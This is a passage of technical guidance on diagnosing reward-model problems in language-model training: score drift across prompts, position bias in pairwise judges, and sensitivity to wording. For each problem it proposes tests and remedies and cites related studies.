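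- Scores drift between prompts, so that everything about physics scores above everything about poetry. The cause may be the pairwise loss's free constant for each prompt or, with ratings, lenient labelers who happened to rate the physics. Have the same people rate a sample from both topics, then compare responses with equal ratings. If a pairwise model still scores the physics higher, the free constant is the likely cause, and the comparisons across prompts that Sun and colleagues recommend would pin it down. If a regression model does so, compare the new ratings with the old ones to find the lenient labelers. GRPO is unaffected, because it subtracts each prompt's average.

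- Verdicts change when the two responses swap places. The chosen response may have come first too often in training, or the loss may not have rewarded consistency. Count which place the judge favours when its verdicts flip. If it nearly always favours the first and the training labels do as well, retrain on both orders of every pair. If the flips go both ways equally, the judge is unsure about those pairs, and a reward for being right in both orders is the better remedy. Wang and colleagues assign the places at random, which stops the bias from favouring any one response but leaves the individual verdicts noisy.

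- Scores shift when only the wording changes. An implicit reward model may do this because of its loss, and any reward model may do it if its training data lacked variety. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, test for it by computing $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$ for each pair before and after a change such as added typos. If the average falls by 0.10 and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the effect size is 0.4, which 400 pairs are more than enough to detect even if no ranking has flipped. To find the cause, train an explicit model on the same pairs and repeat the test. If its confidence falls just as much, the data are the likelier cause. Because confidence depends on the scale of the scores, rescale both models to the same typical gap first.
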